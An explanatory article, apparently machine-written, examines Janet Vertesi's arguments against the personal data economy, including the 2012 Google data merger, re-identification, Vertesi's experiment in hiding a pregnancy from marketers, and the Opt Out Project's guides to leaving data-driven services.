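# Janet Vertesi's case for opting out of data-driven surveillance technology

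## Who Janet Vertesi is and what they object to in the personal data economy

Janet Vertesi is an associate professor of sociology at Princeton University and a public critic of businesses that depend on personal data. Most of Vertesi's research is on other subjects, including fifteen years spent with the teams that run NASA's robotic spacecraft, studying how scientists and engineers share data and reach decisions. Two books came out of that work, *Seeing Like a Rover* (2015) and *Shaping Science* (2020). The Conversation's profile, *Janet Vertesi*, lists an M.Phil. from Cambridge and a Ph.D. from Cornell. Another profile, also titled *Janet Vertesi*, from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, uses the label "conscientious objector to the personal data economy". The personal data economy is Vertesi's name for the businesses that collect, combine, sell and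 act on information about individuals. A conscientious objector refuses their services on principle and accepts the consequences. Vertesi gave up Google in 2012, tried to hide a pregnancy from marketers in 2013–14, and since October 2022 has run a website, the Opt Out Project, on how to opt out, which here means anything from changing a setting to leaving a service. The site sent out a newsletter as recently as 19 November 2026. Vertesi also belongs to Princeton Societal AI, a research group on people and computers described in *Experimenting in the Classroom, Professors Weigh Whether AI Is Friend or Foe* (Opperman, 2026).

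### How tracking and targeted advertising work

A web page usually loads pieces from several companies besides the one the reader meant to visit. Unless the browser blocks it, any of them can store a cookie, a small file with an identifying number, and read that number on every other site that carries its code. After a few weeks the company has a list of pages opened in that browser, though not necessarily the name of the person who opened them. Browser fingerprinting produces a similar list without a cookie by recording a machine's screen size, fonts and settings until the combination is rare enough to recognise.

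Shops do much the same at the till with loyalty and payment cards. The MIT Press Reader's *The Fantasy of Opting Out* adds toll passes, number-plate cameras and electricity meters, whose readings show when someone gets up and switches on the coffee maker. In an essay on Disney's parks, excerpted by The Living Library, Vertesi lists card swipes, hotel key cards, ride photographs and wristbands with radio tags.

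Companies make money from personal data by sorting people. A firm that sells nappies will pay more to reach new parents than to reach everybody, so a company that holds personal records infers who is probably a new parent and sells the firm advertising space on that person's screen. Data brokers sell the records themselves. In both cases a longer record allows a better guess, and joining two records about the same person is an easy way to get one. Nakashima (2012), in *Google to merge user data across more services*, gave the mild example of someone who spent an hour searching the web for skateboards and would then probably find the skateboarder Tony Hawk among YouTube's next suggestions.

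### Why Vertesi left Google

Nakashima was reporting the change that made Vertesi an objector. Google's *Updating our privacy policies and terms of service* (2012) announced on 24 January that from 1 March one policy would replace more than 60, and that the company would treat each account holder as "a single user across all our products". Vertesi had been an early Gmail user and kept a calendar and travel plans with Google. In Reimagining the Internet's podcast interview *The Mars Rover Isn't Stealing Our Data, with Janet Vertesi*, Vertesi tells the internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman that the merger was the company's "cardinal sin", and recalls looking for a way to refuse it but finding no button for "no" and nobody to phone. In an earlier interview, ThinkProgress' *Meet The Woman Who Did Everything In Her Power*, Vertesi also gave a more personal trigger, saying that Google knew about Vertesi's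 engagement before anybody else did.

Google announced that it would combine data, which ThinkProgress wrongly reported as an announcement that it would be able to read every email and chat. Google (2012), in *Google's new Privacy Policy*, replied that its policies had always let it combine information from different products, with restrictions on YouTube and search histories, and that the new policy lifted those restrictions. That is a smaller change than Vertesi describes, since in Vertesi's account YouTube activity had until then stayed on YouTube and mail had stayed in mail. The change still covered what people search for and watch, which are probably among the most revealing records Google has.

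Google also disputed that users had no choice. Writing for Google, Chavez (2012) pointed out in *Changing our privacy policies, not our privacy controls* that anyone could still search, watch videos and get directions without signing in, and a colleague suggested separate accounts for separate services. EPIC's *Google Changes Privacy Practices, Consolidates User Data* (2012) concluded from the same facts that users could escape only by staying signed out or leaving. EPIC's reading seems fairer for people who had to sign in to use their mail and calendar, although separate accounts would have helped a patient user.

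European authorities later took up the complaint. The French data protection regulator fined Google 150,000 euros, the maximum for a first offence, after finding among other things that the company combined data across its services without a legal basis; Google appealed in January 2014, the digital-rights network EDRi reported. Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required Google to offer something close to the button Vertesi wanted. According to Google's *About DMA and your linked services*, users in the EU can unlink Search, YouTube, Maps, Chrome and a few other services from one another. In most of the EU, they can't unlink Photos, Workspace or the Gemini apps.

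### How harmless files add up to a person

The merger alarmed Vertesi because of a result from computer science about how few facts it takes to identify someone. A bit here is a fact that halves the number of people someone could be. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Those Prying Eyes* explains that 33 independent bits are enough to pick out one person among more than seven billion ($2^{33}$ is about 8.6 billion). Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan named a blog "33 Bits of Entropy" after this result.

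Here is how that works on a small scale. In 2007, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), 21,733 people lived in the Beverly Hills ZIP code 90210. Suppose that a shop has a customer's ZIP code and no name. A fitness app has the same person's sex and birthday, without the year, and a video service has only the year of birth. Each file on its own describes a crowd. Put the shop's file together with the app's and the crowd shrinks to

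$$\frac{21{,}733}{2 \times 365} \approx 30$$

people, of all ages. Add the year of birth and there will usually be one left. The sum assumes that the facts are independent and that something ties the three records to the same customer. A single account across many services is exactly such a tie.

The result is one unnamed person. Sweeney (2000) showed in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* how that person's name could be found. Medical records without names often kept the patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex, and voter rolls listed the same three details with names. The voter list Sweeney used had 2 sexes, 5 ZIP codes and 100 years of 365 birthdays, which makes 365,000 possible combinations for 54,805 voters. If the voters were spread evenly, about 86% of them would have a unique combination. The true share is lower because real voters bunch at some ages. When a medical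 record matches exactly one voter, the diagnosis can be linked to that voter's name. *Privacy, ethics, and data access*, a 2018 case study of how social scientists shared sensitive family data, cites Sweeney's attack as proof that the danger is real.

It is less certain how common such matches are. Sweeney estimated that the three facts single out 87% of the US population, according to Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*. Golle used the next census and got 63% in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*. The supplement to *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization* (2015) argues that a person who is unique in a dataset is not thereby identified, because an attacker still needs a second source with names in it. ITIF (2011), a technology policy think tank, complained that campaigners had turned the 33 bits into an all-purpose argument that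 virtually any information identifies somebody.

Both objections are valid against loose claims about "anonymous data", but they are weaker against Vertesi, whose target in 2012 was a company that already held the names. More recent research also weakens them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that re-identified pseudonymous users of the forum Hacker News with high precision, using only their profiles and conversations. Older attacks needed structured data such as ZIP codes, but the agent worked from ordinary prose and quickly did what would take a human investigator hours per person.

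Identifiability is only the technical background to Vertesi's objection to the personal data economy. The objection rests on five further claims, and a reader can accept some and reject others. Together they resemble what the scholar Shoshana Zuboff calls surveillance capitalism. Longreads' *The Hidden Pregnancy Experiment* (2024) quotes Zuboff's definition of it as an economic order that takes human experience as "free raw material" for prediction and sales. Vertesi uses the phrase too, but starts from what one person runs into when trying to refuse the economic system that Zuboff theorizes. Vertesi's worry about changing governments would also hold even if nobody profited from the data.

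### A service that lives on advertising has a reason to remember

In the ThinkProgress interview, Vertesi described how a company's server sits between two people who think they are just talking to each other. The company earns its money from what the server stores, so it has a reason to store everything. In *My Experiment Opting Out of Big Data*, an essay for Time, Vertesi (2014) contrasted this with an earlier internet on which most exchanges vanished.

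Companies don't always act on this incentive, because they have others, such as keeping customers who might be put off. In 2014 Vertesi could correctly say that Google scanned users' mail to target advertisements, but three years later the company gave the practice up, as Vanian (2017) reported in *Google Will Stop Scanning Emails for Advertising Purposes*. But it kept storing the mail and went on personalising Gmail's advertisements from users' account settings. Vertesi also tends to talk as though companies sell people's data outright. Data brokers do, but Google has consistently said that it does not sell personal information, and its business as described above doesn't require it to. The claim about memory still holds, since a company that sells only access to an audience profits from knowing the audience well.

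### The screen shows a conversation and hides the collection

Someone who writes to a friend on Facebook sees the message but not the recording and analysis of it. Vertesi goes further in the Time essay, saying that companies hope users will forget they are making a trade at all. The evidence given is that two relatives who sent congratulations by private message were surprised to learn that Facebook could see the messages. Their surprise shows that the misunderstanding exists, but not that anyone planned it.

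Google publicized the policy widely in 2012. It emailed its users, put a notice on its homepage and called the effort the largest user education campaign in its history. That winter it also advertised its privacy tips in New York subway stations, and Vertesi remembers sitting on the subway looking at cheerful Google advertisements about privacy.

Vertesi's stronger argument holds even when people are told about the data collection. They get one notice, but the collection continues every day with no sign of it on the screen. Vertesi told ThinkProgress that people do know "to a certain extent" and carry on because their friends and family expect them to. On that account, the problem is inattention more than ignorance, along with the social consequences of acting on what they know.

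### Small conveniences buy consent

Vertesi uses the word "microconvenience" for the few seconds or little money people save in return for letting their data move. A form fills in their address, or a shop gives them a discount for using a loyalty card. No single trade seems worth refusing. Meanwhile, Vertesi says, the companies make alternatives harder to find, for instance by buying up competitors, and make leaving unpleasant. When Vertesi tried to close a Gmail account, Google displayed a message about how many thousands of conversations it held and, once the mail was gone, another saying that its servers were feeling unloved. More recent evidence suggests that obstruction is common well beyond Google. EPIC's *Good Luck Opting Out* (2026) catalogues companies' opt-out procedures and finds pre-ticked boxes, important information that is hard to find, and requirements to log in or pay for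 a subscription before opting out.

Zuckerman was not persuaded, at least about email. He uses Gmail because he got sick of running his own mail server and fighting spam. He told Vertesi that Google surely knows more about him than any other big technology company does, but so far he has found the trade worth making. This is the most serious difficulty for Vertesi's position, because Zuckerman studies the internet professionally and nobody can say he was tricked. Gmail also saves him more than three seconds. Vertesi conceded that doing without Google is a lifestyle choice and a growing burden.

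But Zuckerman added that perhaps he hadn't thought about it as thoroughly as Vertesi had. He also can't consent for the people who write to him, whose emails end up on Google's servers whatever they think of Google. And the large providers create part of the burden he escaped. Vertesi, who runs a mail server, finds that incoming spam is manageable and that the real problem is outgoing mail, which the big companies' filters put in the spam folder. If that experience is typical, some of Gmail's advantage comes from its size rather than its quality. Vertesi's interviews and essays don't include a survey of how many users have weighed the trade as Zuckerman has.

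### Data given in one setting turns up in another

For this step Vertesi borrows from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whose idea of contextual integrity holds that every setting has norms about where information may go, and that breaking those norms is what violates privacy. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but telling the patient's employer the same thing would be obviously wrong. On this view, the useful question about data is whether it has gone somewhere that the people who shared it had no reason to expect, rather than whether it is public or secret.

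Vertesi makes a sociological argument that people behave differently with colleagues, relatives and strangers, and that a company removes the separation between these relationships when it merges all its records about them. Google responded in 2012 that the data had stayed within the company. It said it was sharing more of a user's information with that user, for example by using location, calendar and traffic data to warn them that they would be late.

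Many people would like that warning, and contextual integrity gives no reason to forbid it if users have come to expect it. Norms change, so a critic who appeals to them has to show what they currently are. Still, a transfer isn't automatically acceptable because one company owns both ends. If someone searches for a symptom and later sees ads for a treatment beside a video, information has moved between two settings, even if it never left Google.

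### Laws and owners change

Vertesi's last claim is that people judge the risk of sharing something by current laws and owners, but the record may outlast both. Vertesi gives three examples in the podcast.

The oldest is family history. Vertesi had relatives in Hungary who lived as fully integrated citizens until the Nazis arrived, and half of them were then murdered as Jews. The change was less sudden than this suggests, because Hungary began passing its own anti-Jewish laws in 1938, six years before the German occupation. The example shows how far a state can turn against people who had felt safe, but Vertesi mentions no records, so it doesn't show that records caused the harm.

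In May 2022, after the leak of a draft ruling that would overturn Roe v. Wade, the 1973 decision that protected the right to abortion, Vertesi wrote an op-ed for the Los Angeles Times, which the Miami Herald also ran as *I hid my pregnancy from the internet*. Vertesi warned that reading about pregnancy, using a period tracker or confiding in a friend over Facebook Messenger could become evidence of criminal intent, and that even a smartwatch that measures body temperature might reveal a pregnancy. Vertesi also cited the sociologist Sarah Brayne's finding that police use consumer data, including pizza delivery addresses. *With Roe v. Wade in jeopardy, some fear tech surveillance of pregnancy* (Dale, 2022), an Associated Press report, had described the same fear two days earlier. The Supreme Court did overturn Roe that June, so Vertesi was right that the law could change after people had handed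 over their data. The warning that such data could become evidence was still a forecast. Vertesi named no prosecution built on these records, either in the op-ed or in the later podcast, so the argument is about what prosecutors could do, not how often they do it.

When Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, Vertesi says, users discovered that a platform they had joined for one purpose might now serve another, and many left. This example is weaker, since disliking a new owner is not the same as being harmed by old data. Vertesi had a better example in March 2025, when the DNA-testing company 23andMe was heading into insolvency. Opt Out Project's *Smartwatch, Echo, and 23andMe, oh my!* told customers to delete their records before the company could sell them. Customers can't change their genome after such a sale the way they could change a password.

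By January 2025, Vertesi's language had become stronger. In a post from that month, which Kingery (2025) republished, Vertesi wrote that data "can and will be used against you". The claim that data can be used this way is well supported, but the claim that it will be is not, for most people and most data. Taken literally, it would condemn hospital files and school registers along with advertising profiles, since a hostile government could misuse those too. The argument works better if it weighs the benefit of keeping data against the risk. A hospital file may save the patient's life, which is worth some risk from a future government. A ten-year log of somebody's searches, kept to choose advertisements, has much less benefit to justify the same risk.

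## The pregnancy experiment and the argument that opting out is not a free choice

In 2012 Google told its critics that they could sign out, split their accounts or leave. Vertesi spent her pregnancy in 2013–14 finding out how hard it is to escape data collection. She was starting a study of how people keep personal information online, and wondered whether she could go nine months without marketers learning about the baby. She presented the results in April 2014 at Theorizing the Web, a conference in New York, and published the Time essay on 1 May.

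### What kind of experiment it was

The experiment had no control group. Vertesi has explained its logic with two ideas from sociology. One is infrastructural inversion, the term Vertesi used in the ThinkProgress interview for making a system that people use without noticing, such as the water supply or the internet, visible enough to think about. Online tracking is hard to notice when it works, so Vertesi tried to avoid it and paid attention to what made that difficult.

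The other idea is the breaching experiment, in which a sociologist breaks an unspoken social rule and watches how people react. On the Reimagining the Internet podcast, Vertesi applied the term to living without Google and gave the example of a chess player who takes a queen with an illegal move. In the pregnancy experiment, Vertesi broke the less formal rules that expectant parents share the news on Facebook, shoppers accept discounts, and people pay for expensive things by card.

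One case can be enough to show that such a rule exists, but not how many people would encounter it or how much it would burden them on average. Vertesi nevertheless drew a conclusion about users in general.

### Why marketers want to know about a pregnancy

New parents make big purchases and pick brands they may stay with for years. According to both Salon's *One woman's attempt to hide her pregnancy from big data* and Every Little Thing Magazine's *How One Woman Hid Her Pregnancy From Big Data*, Vertesi said in the talk that an average person's marketing data was worth 10 cents and a pregnant woman's $1.50. In the Time essay, she cites a much larger ratio from the Financial Times, writing that marketers may pay as much to identify one pregnancy as they would for the age, sex and location of 200 people.

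The ratios of 15 and 200 can both be right because they compare different things. The first uses everything marketers know about a person, while the second uses only age, sex and location. If both were right, those three facts would be worth $1.50 / 200, or three quarters of a cent per person, well under the 10 cents for everything. Zuckerman did not make this distinction in the podcast when he said that a pregnant woman's data could be worth 200 times a non-pregnant person's. Salon names no source for the smaller figures except Vertesi, so they are rough at best. The experiment only requires that data about a pregnancy be unusually valuable, and both comparisons support that.

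Vertesi also had a story about the retailer Target in mind. According to the Time essay, Target tracked a Minnesota teenager's purchases and sent her advertisements for baby supplies, which revealed her pregnancy to her father. In the ThinkProgress interview, Vertesi said instead that Target knew before the girl did, a mistake Zuckerman later made too. The podcast Technically Optimistic gives the correct version and credits the New York Times Magazine. In that version, the girl already knew she was pregnant and Target exposed it to her father, which is closer to Vertesi's concern.

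The story is one anecdote about an unnamed family. Target did try to predict pregnancies from purchases such as unscented lotion, vitamins and cotton balls, as the health-privacy scholar Prince (2022) recalls in *I Tried to Keep My Pregnancy Secret*. But FlowingData's *Hiding a pregnancy from advertisers* (2014) mentions the false positives. A shop that sends baby coupons to enough women will reach some pregnant teenagers, and coupons sent to women who aren't pregnant don't make the news, so the anecdote is poor evidence of how accurate Target's predictions were.

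### How the couple hid the pregnancy

Vertesi and her husband phoned their friends and relatives, explained the experiment and asked them to put nothing about the pregnancy online. Marketplace's *Hiding pregnancy from the marketing machine* reported that the couple "avoided social media", which is misleading. Vertesi stayed on Facebook and Twitter but didn't mention the pregnancy there. She kept her Facebook account partly because colleagues socialised on the site and partly because closing it would have been "maybe too easy" and taught her less.

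Most of the other precautions removed something that would let a company join two records about the same person:

- For baby websites and lists of names, Vertesi used Tor, free software that hides a user's network address by relaying web traffic through several computers. All other browsing stayed in a normal browser.
- The couple bought vitamins, maternity clothes and baby equipment in cash where they could, and turned down loyalty cards.
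- For online purchases they opened a separate Amazon account with an email address on a personal server. They paid with gift cards that they had bought with cash, and had parcels sent to a locker in Manhattan, which Vertesi opened under a pseudonym, according to the op-ed in the Miami Herald.

Amazon could still see that someone was buying baby things, but the account had no bank card, home address or familiar email address linking it to Vertesi.

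Vertesi deliberately did not use an ad blocker, because she was using the advertisements she saw to judge whether companies had detected her pregnancy. If nappy advertisements started to appear in her normal browser, they probably had. The test was crude, since a company can know about a pregnancy without advertising to the person, and can show someone nappy advertisements merely because of their age and sex.

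### What happened

Seven months in, an uncle congratulated Vertesi in a private Facebook message. She deleted the thread, unfriended him at once and emailed to ask why he had done it. He replied that he hadn't put it on her wall, the public part of a profile. Another relative made the same mistake over Facebook chat a few weeks later.

Vertesi also began to hold back on ordinary subjects, because even a happy birthday message might prompt the person to reply with public congratulations on the baby. Refusing loyalty cards meant losing discounts, and buying in person meant paying Manhattan prices. Vertesi told ThinkProgress that the experiment was far more work than expected.

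The Time essay's headline comes from the couple's attempt to buy a stroller listed on Amazon. Vertesi's husband took $500 in cash to a Rite Aid pharmacy to buy gift cards and saw a notice behind the cashier stating that the store "has an obligation to report excessive transactions to the authorities". Vertesi had been joking for months about being on a watch list for using Tor and withdrawing so much cash.

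There is no good evidence that the shop reported them or that any authority acted. Vertesi said in 2014 that the FBI had never come to the door. Years later, Zuckerman said on Technically Optimistic that the experiment "eventually got her investigated for terrorism", but he gave no details. Vertesi mentions no investigation in the podcast with him or in the 2022 op-ed. Zuckerman was probably misremembering the notice.

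### Whether the secret held

The Dish's *The Myth Of Opting Out* said that Vertesi "failed to escape the reach of big data". But in the essay that Longreads excerpted, Jia Tolentino wrote that Vertesi kept the pregnancy hidden digitally until the birth. Vertesi herself wrote in the Miami Herald op-ed that she received no nappy advertisements, unsolicited catalogues or formula samples.

The Dish supports its verdict only with the awkwardness and the gift cards, which are difficulties of the attempt, not signs that a marketer found out. Still, the two relatives' messages did put news of the pregnancy on Facebook's servers, and deleting a thread doesn't guarantee that the company deletes its copy. So at least one company had the information, but as far as Vertesi could tell, nobody used it to sell anything. Vertesi also wrote in the op-ed that the data had not been sold, which nobody in Vertesi's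 position could have observed.

Others have had less success. A colleague who tried to repeat the experiment lasted seven months before an online gift registry revealed the pregnancy. Prince paid cash, used non-tracking search engines and a VPN, which hides a user's network address, and left the phone at home or turned off its location during medical appointments. An advertisement for nappies still appeared, possibly by coincidence, the week Prince lost the pregnancy.

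### The argument from cost

Vertesi used the experiment against the idea that users who dislike data collection will "vote with their feet". The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Companies answer complaints about data collection by saying that unhappy users can leave.
2. That is a good answer only if leaving is affordable and socially acceptable.
3. It is neither. Avoiding collection takes money and work, damages relationships and makes people look like criminals.
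4. So a user who stays has not thereby consented.

The argument shows that companies can't infer agreement from the fact that people stay, because many people who object would stay too. That is enough to rebut the companies' answer. Vertesi's phrase "no real choice" suggests a stronger conclusion, that nobody who stays has really agreed. This doesn't follow, since some people may have weighed the trade and accepted it. Zuckerman may be one of them, although he wasn't sure that he had thought it through.

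How much a company may reasonably expect people to give up to opt out depends on what they are escaping. In the comments under Hargittai's *Keeping your personal info private* (2014), a blog post about the experiment, one reader doubted that targeted advertising was a substantial burden and thought it far less personal than being scrutinised by neighbours in a small community. Another replied that villagers know as much about their neighbours as their neighbours know about them, while people at Google can know a great deal about someone who has no idea who they are. On this view, the problem is unequal power. Prince's advertisement also shows that even badly targeted advertising can hurt.

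The evidence for the third step is one household's account of itself. This weakness matters less because the household was unusually well placed to opt out, and most people who tried would probably find it harder. Vertesi had technical skill and had planned the pregnancy. According to the op-ed, she could also afford to pay full price, lived where cash purchases were anonymous and, as a white woman, raised little suspicion when buying large gift cards.

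Most people wouldn't set a goal as strict as Vertesi's, though. She wanted no company to find out about her pregnancy for nine months. Somebody who only wanted to see fewer advertisements could install an ad blocker in a few minutes. Voting with one's feet also means leaving, whereas Vertesi stayed on Facebook and tried to hide something from it, which may well be harder than closing the account. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to keep a secret from companies than of how hard it is to leave them.

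### Money and labour

The lost discounts are the weakest support for Vertesi's argument that opting out is not a free choice. With a loyalty card, a shop pays customers for information, and a customer who declines keeps the information and pays the normal price. The lost discount could simply be a fair price for privacy. Vertesi's figures give some reason to doubt this. If a pregnant woman's data is worth $1.50, a shop that gives cardholders $20 off over nine months is charging others much more than their data is worth. But the shop is also paying for repeat custom, and it may use the data many times. It's hard to say whether customers who refuse the card pay a penalty without knowing how the shop sets its prices. Either way, poorer customers are less able to turn down the discount.

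The labour is a more serious drawback. A May 2026 study by EPIC examined a much less ambitious way of opting out than Vertesi's. Two reviewers separately went through the opt-out procedures of 15 data brokers, four social media companies, nine other large technology companies, six surveillance vendors and four dating apps, a total of 38 with Google and Meta each counted twice. The reviewers started in a clean browser session, checked each stage against a list of manipulative designs and stopped just before submitting the request.

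| What the EPIC reviewers found | Companies, out of 38 |
|---|---|
| Confusing or misleading language | more than 20 |
| No clear link to the opt-out form in the privacy policy | at least 17 |
| No clear link to it on the homepage | at least 15 |
| Several separate forms for a full opt-out | at least 15 |
| No clear statement of the opt-out's limits | at least 14 |
| A log-in or paid subscription before opting out | at least 11 or 12 (EPIC gives both) |
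| A privacy form with no option to stop sale and sharing | 6 |
| Options preselected in the company's favour | 4 |

Some opt-out procedures look close to useless. Whitepages, which sells profiles of people, asks them for the web address of each profile they want removed, but puts some of those profiles behind a paywall. Its competitor Spokeo warns people that their information may reappear without notice and tells them to keep checking.

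EPIC campaigns for stronger privacy laws and lists Vertesi on its website, so it is not a neutral source. It also chose companies it considered risky, so the counts don't describe companies in general. A missing opt-out isn't necessarily manipulative, since a company that doesn't sell or share data has nothing to opt out of. The reviewers never submitted any requests, so the study didn't test whether companies honour them. Even so, the counts are direct evidence that opting out is often harder than it needs to be, and here the companies are responsible for the difficulty.

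The law has made some of this work easier since 2014. According to EPIC, 21 US states give residents a right to opt out of certain uses of their data, and 12 of them require companies to obey an automatic opt-out signal that a browser can send to every site it visits. EPIC left these signals out of its study. Where they work, they weaken Vertesi's third step considerably, at least for people who only want companies to stop selling their data.

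### Relationships

Vertesi told ThinkProgress that the experiment confused her family more than it upset them. Colleagues were less patient with her refusal to use Google. At an early meeting about digital humanities at Princeton, one asked whether she was still doing the "no Google thing" and whether it would make sharing documents difficult. Vertesi compared avoiding Google to being a vegetarian at Thanksgiving.

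The comparison partly works against Vertesi, because hardly anyone would say that an awkward dinner deprives people of the choice to be vegetarian. Privacy differs from diet in that other people can undo the choice by accident, as Vertesi's uncle could by sending a friendly message that disclosed the pregnancy. The secret depended on every friend and relative understanding the request and remembering it for nine months. Some people have also become more helpful with time, and Vertesi says some colleagues now gladly email a file every week to keep Vertesi off a Google site.

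*Exiting the captaverse* (Szakolczai, 2023) describes a criminologist's own attempt to opt out and live what the paper calls an "offlife". Szakolczai, now at the University of Glasgow, deleted all social media accounts in June 2016, and in 2018 gave up streaming services and switched to a basic phone for calls. Friends were annoyed. Some saw it as parasitic when Szakolczai, who had given up online maps, asked them to look up directions on theirs. Szakolczai eventually accepted that the experiment had been inconsiderate to other people, and concluded, "My alternative did not prove a real alternative."

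This supports Vertesi on the social drawbacks of opting out, but it is another self-report by a scholar who already distrusted data collection. The two accounts are not fully independent, because Szakolczai knew Vertesi's experiment and partly modelled the offlife on it. Szakolczai also found benefits in leaving, including less screen time and a feeling of closeness to people nearby.

### Looking like a criminal

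In the talk, Vertesi argued that paying by card or online has become a moral norm, so that someone who avoids it seems immoral or even criminal. The notice at Rite Aid is weak support for this. The shop presumably displayed it because of rules against financial crime, and would have had the same reason to do so if nobody had ever tracked a shopper online. The couple could also have avoided gift cards by paying cash for a stroller in a shop, as they did for other things.

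But who is responsible doesn't matter much to the person at the till. Stores watch for large purchases of prepaid cards because criminals use them to hide who is paying. Vertesi wanted to hide the same thing, and a store can't easily tell her from a criminal. Anyone who wants to make a large online purchase without leaving a name is likely to have this problem, even if every company involved is acting reasonably. This is a real drawback of opting out, but Google and Facebook couldn't remove it.

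Szakolczai had a similar experience during the Covid-19 pandemic. When governments began to rely on contact-tracing apps and digital certificates, a phone without them, which had once attracted curiosity and sometimes pity, now looked like a sign of dissent. This suspicion also had little to do with advertising, and public health was a good reason to want people's data.

### When the large providers make leaving harder

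The spam filters that catch mail from Vertesi's own server are better evidence against the technology companies. Vertesi told Reimagining the Internet that the large providers keep adding rules that suit them, and Zuckerman agreed that email becomes very difficult for anyone outside the big systems.

The providers may have an innocent reason for distrusting small, unfamiliar servers, since spammers run them too and a filter that trusted them all would let spam through. Vertesi has not shown that the companies mean to punish people for leaving, and one server is not enough to show how often this filtering happens. But the argument that opting out is not a free choice doesn't require bad intentions. If enough people use a few large providers, those providers' filters determine whether anyone else's mail arrives, and a person who has left Gmail still needs Google to accept their mail to the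 people who stayed.

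## How Vertesi opts out, helps others do it, and answers critics

In 2014 Vertesi said she wouldn't recommend the pregnancy experiment to others, but in October 2022 she began publishing instructions for opting out. In *Website up and running!* (2022), the first issue of the Opt Out Project's newsletter, she promised guides to leaving an online service, keeping a pregnancy undetectable and visiting Disney without leaving a trace. She told Reimagining the Internet that the end of Roe v. Wade was part of the reason. She had also continued to avoid data collection after the birth, because she now wanted to keep advertisers away from the child.

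The instructions are compatible with her argument that opting out is not a free choice, although it seems odd to tell people to leave when leaving is so hard that companies can't treat staying as consent. The difficulty can change, and a guide that saves people the research reduces it. But if Vertesi ever made opting out easy, companies could more fairly say that anyone who stays has chosen to.

Vertesi has never asked for total refusal. Even during the pregnancy she stayed on Facebook and bought things from Amazon. When she announced a 21-day "cyber-cleanse" in the Opt Out Project's *New Year, New Digital You* (2025), she wrote that it was "not an attempt at total obfuscation" and that she couldn't promise to make anyone "traceless to the dedicated sleuth". Her standard of success is less strict than it was in 2013–14, when one friendly message from an uncle was enough to spoil the secret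 of her pregnancy. Someone who starts the cleanse and closes only two accounts out of ten has already achieved something.

### Leaving one service at a time

The cleanse began on 1 January 2025, with one post a day on changing a habit or a service. Participants were to retrieve their old data from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Facebook and X, and start again elsewhere. A group version in spring 2026 spread each day's work over a week. In the Opt Out Project's *The Cybercleanse, redux, videos and tips* (2026), Vertesi told members to draw up "Data Roadmaps" and plan to leave services one at a time.

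The order matters because accounts depend on one another. If somebody closes a Gmail account first, the bank, the electricity company and a dozen shops may still send password resets to it. It is safer to list which service holds what, open the replacement, move the other accounts across and only then close the old one. A similar programme, Rebel Tech Alliance's *The Big Tech Walkout 2026*, has people run Signal alongside their old messaging app because their friends won't all move on the same day.

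Leaving only some services can help more than it seems to. Suppose that ten companies each hold one record about a person. Anyone who wants to join two of those records has

$$\frac{10 \times 9}{2} = 45$$

pairs to choose from. If the person leaves five of the companies and they delete their records, 10 pairs remain. Halving the number of records has removed 78% of the possible joins. This is a best case, since records differ greatly in size and companies may have sold copies before deleting theirs. A person who leaves nine small services and keeps a Google account may have kept most of what matters.

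Vertesi looks for replacements whose makers don't need personal data to earn a living. These usually reduce what other people can learn without eliminating it:

| Instead of | Vertesi uses or recommends | What somebody else can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Her own mail server | Google stores her messages to people who use Gmail |
| An iPhone or Google's Android | A phone that runs Sailfish | The network operator knows roughly where the phone is |
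| Samsung's or Google's texting app | Free apps from Fossify | The phone company still carries the texts |
| Twitter | Mastodon, a network of independently run servers | Whoever runs the server can read messages on it |
| A blogging platform such as Substack | Plain web pages hosted on GitHub | Microsoft, GitHub's owner, probably logs visitors' network addresses |

In the Opt Out Project's *My Privacy Policy* (2022), Vertesi acknowledges the compromise of hosting the site on GitHub. As far as she knew, Microsoft, which owns GitHub, did not track visitors to GitHub pages. She promised to move the site if she learned otherwise, and told worried visitors to use a VPN or Tor. The site has no cookies, analytics or fingerprinting, and she built it with open-source software that loads Google's fonts from the site itself, so visitors' browsers never contact Google. She also asked newsletter subscribers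 to sign up with an alias that forwards to their real address. If a stranger writes to that alias, the subscriber knows which list leaked. The policy is a good example of considered refusal because it discloses the remaining risk and tells readers how to reduce it.

Changing tools isn't always enough. In April 2026 Vertesi warned Signal users to turn off notifications that show names and messages, because the FBI had recovered encrypted messages without breaking the encryption. It used readable copies that Signal had passed to the phone's operating system, which kept them.

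### The phone that failed and the phone that replaced it

Vertesi soldered together her first substitute for a smartphone at the kitchen table, using Raspberry Pis (small, cheap computers) and other parts. She had built computers in the 1990s and thought a phone couldn't be much harder. A basic version more or less worked, but it didn't do what she needed a smartphone to do, and she concluded that building one that did takes hundreds of people.

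She then tried other operating systems and settled on Sailfish, a system based on Linux that former Nokia staff develop at a company called Jolla. By 2023 she was on roughly her sixth Sailfish phone. She told Zuckerman that it doesn't listen to her and that she doesn't get "creepy ads". The lack of ads is weak evidence, as it was during the pregnancy. The better argument for Sailfish is that Jolla sells phones and software, so it has much less reason than Google to study its users.

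In the Opt Out Project's *Reclaimers, Techtonic, Space and more* (2026), Vertesi recommended Jolla's new phone, a mid-range model that runs Android apps without Google's app store. Jolla was shipping it only within the EU, though Vertesi expected it to work on American networks. Running Android apps makes the switch much easier, but it also lets companies the user had left collect data again, as Meta does when someone installs Instagram.

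### A family trip to Disneyland

After her experiment in hiding her pregnancy from many companies, Vertesi tested whether she could hide an entire family visit to Disneyland from the one company that controls the park. *Data Free Disney* (Vertesi, 2023), an essay in the magazine Public Books, begins with a 2010 trip, when Disney didn't record what she ate for dinner or notice that she had ridden Pirates of the Caribbean five times. She argues that Disney has since become a data company.

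A park may have 50,000 visitors a day, most of them carrying phones and many using Disney's app. The app and the phone give away where people walk, and food orders show what they eat. Card payments put names and addresses to purchases. Tickets come with a name, a birth date and a portrait, and cameras on the rides and around the park feed facial-recognition systems. In the *Star Wars* area, even a scavenger hunt records each player's route through its QR codes. At Disney World in Florida, a wristband called a MagicBand ties much of this together. (Creative Good's *New GEL video* (2026), which introduces a talk by Vertesi, places the family's trip at Disney World, but her own newsletter says Disneyland.)

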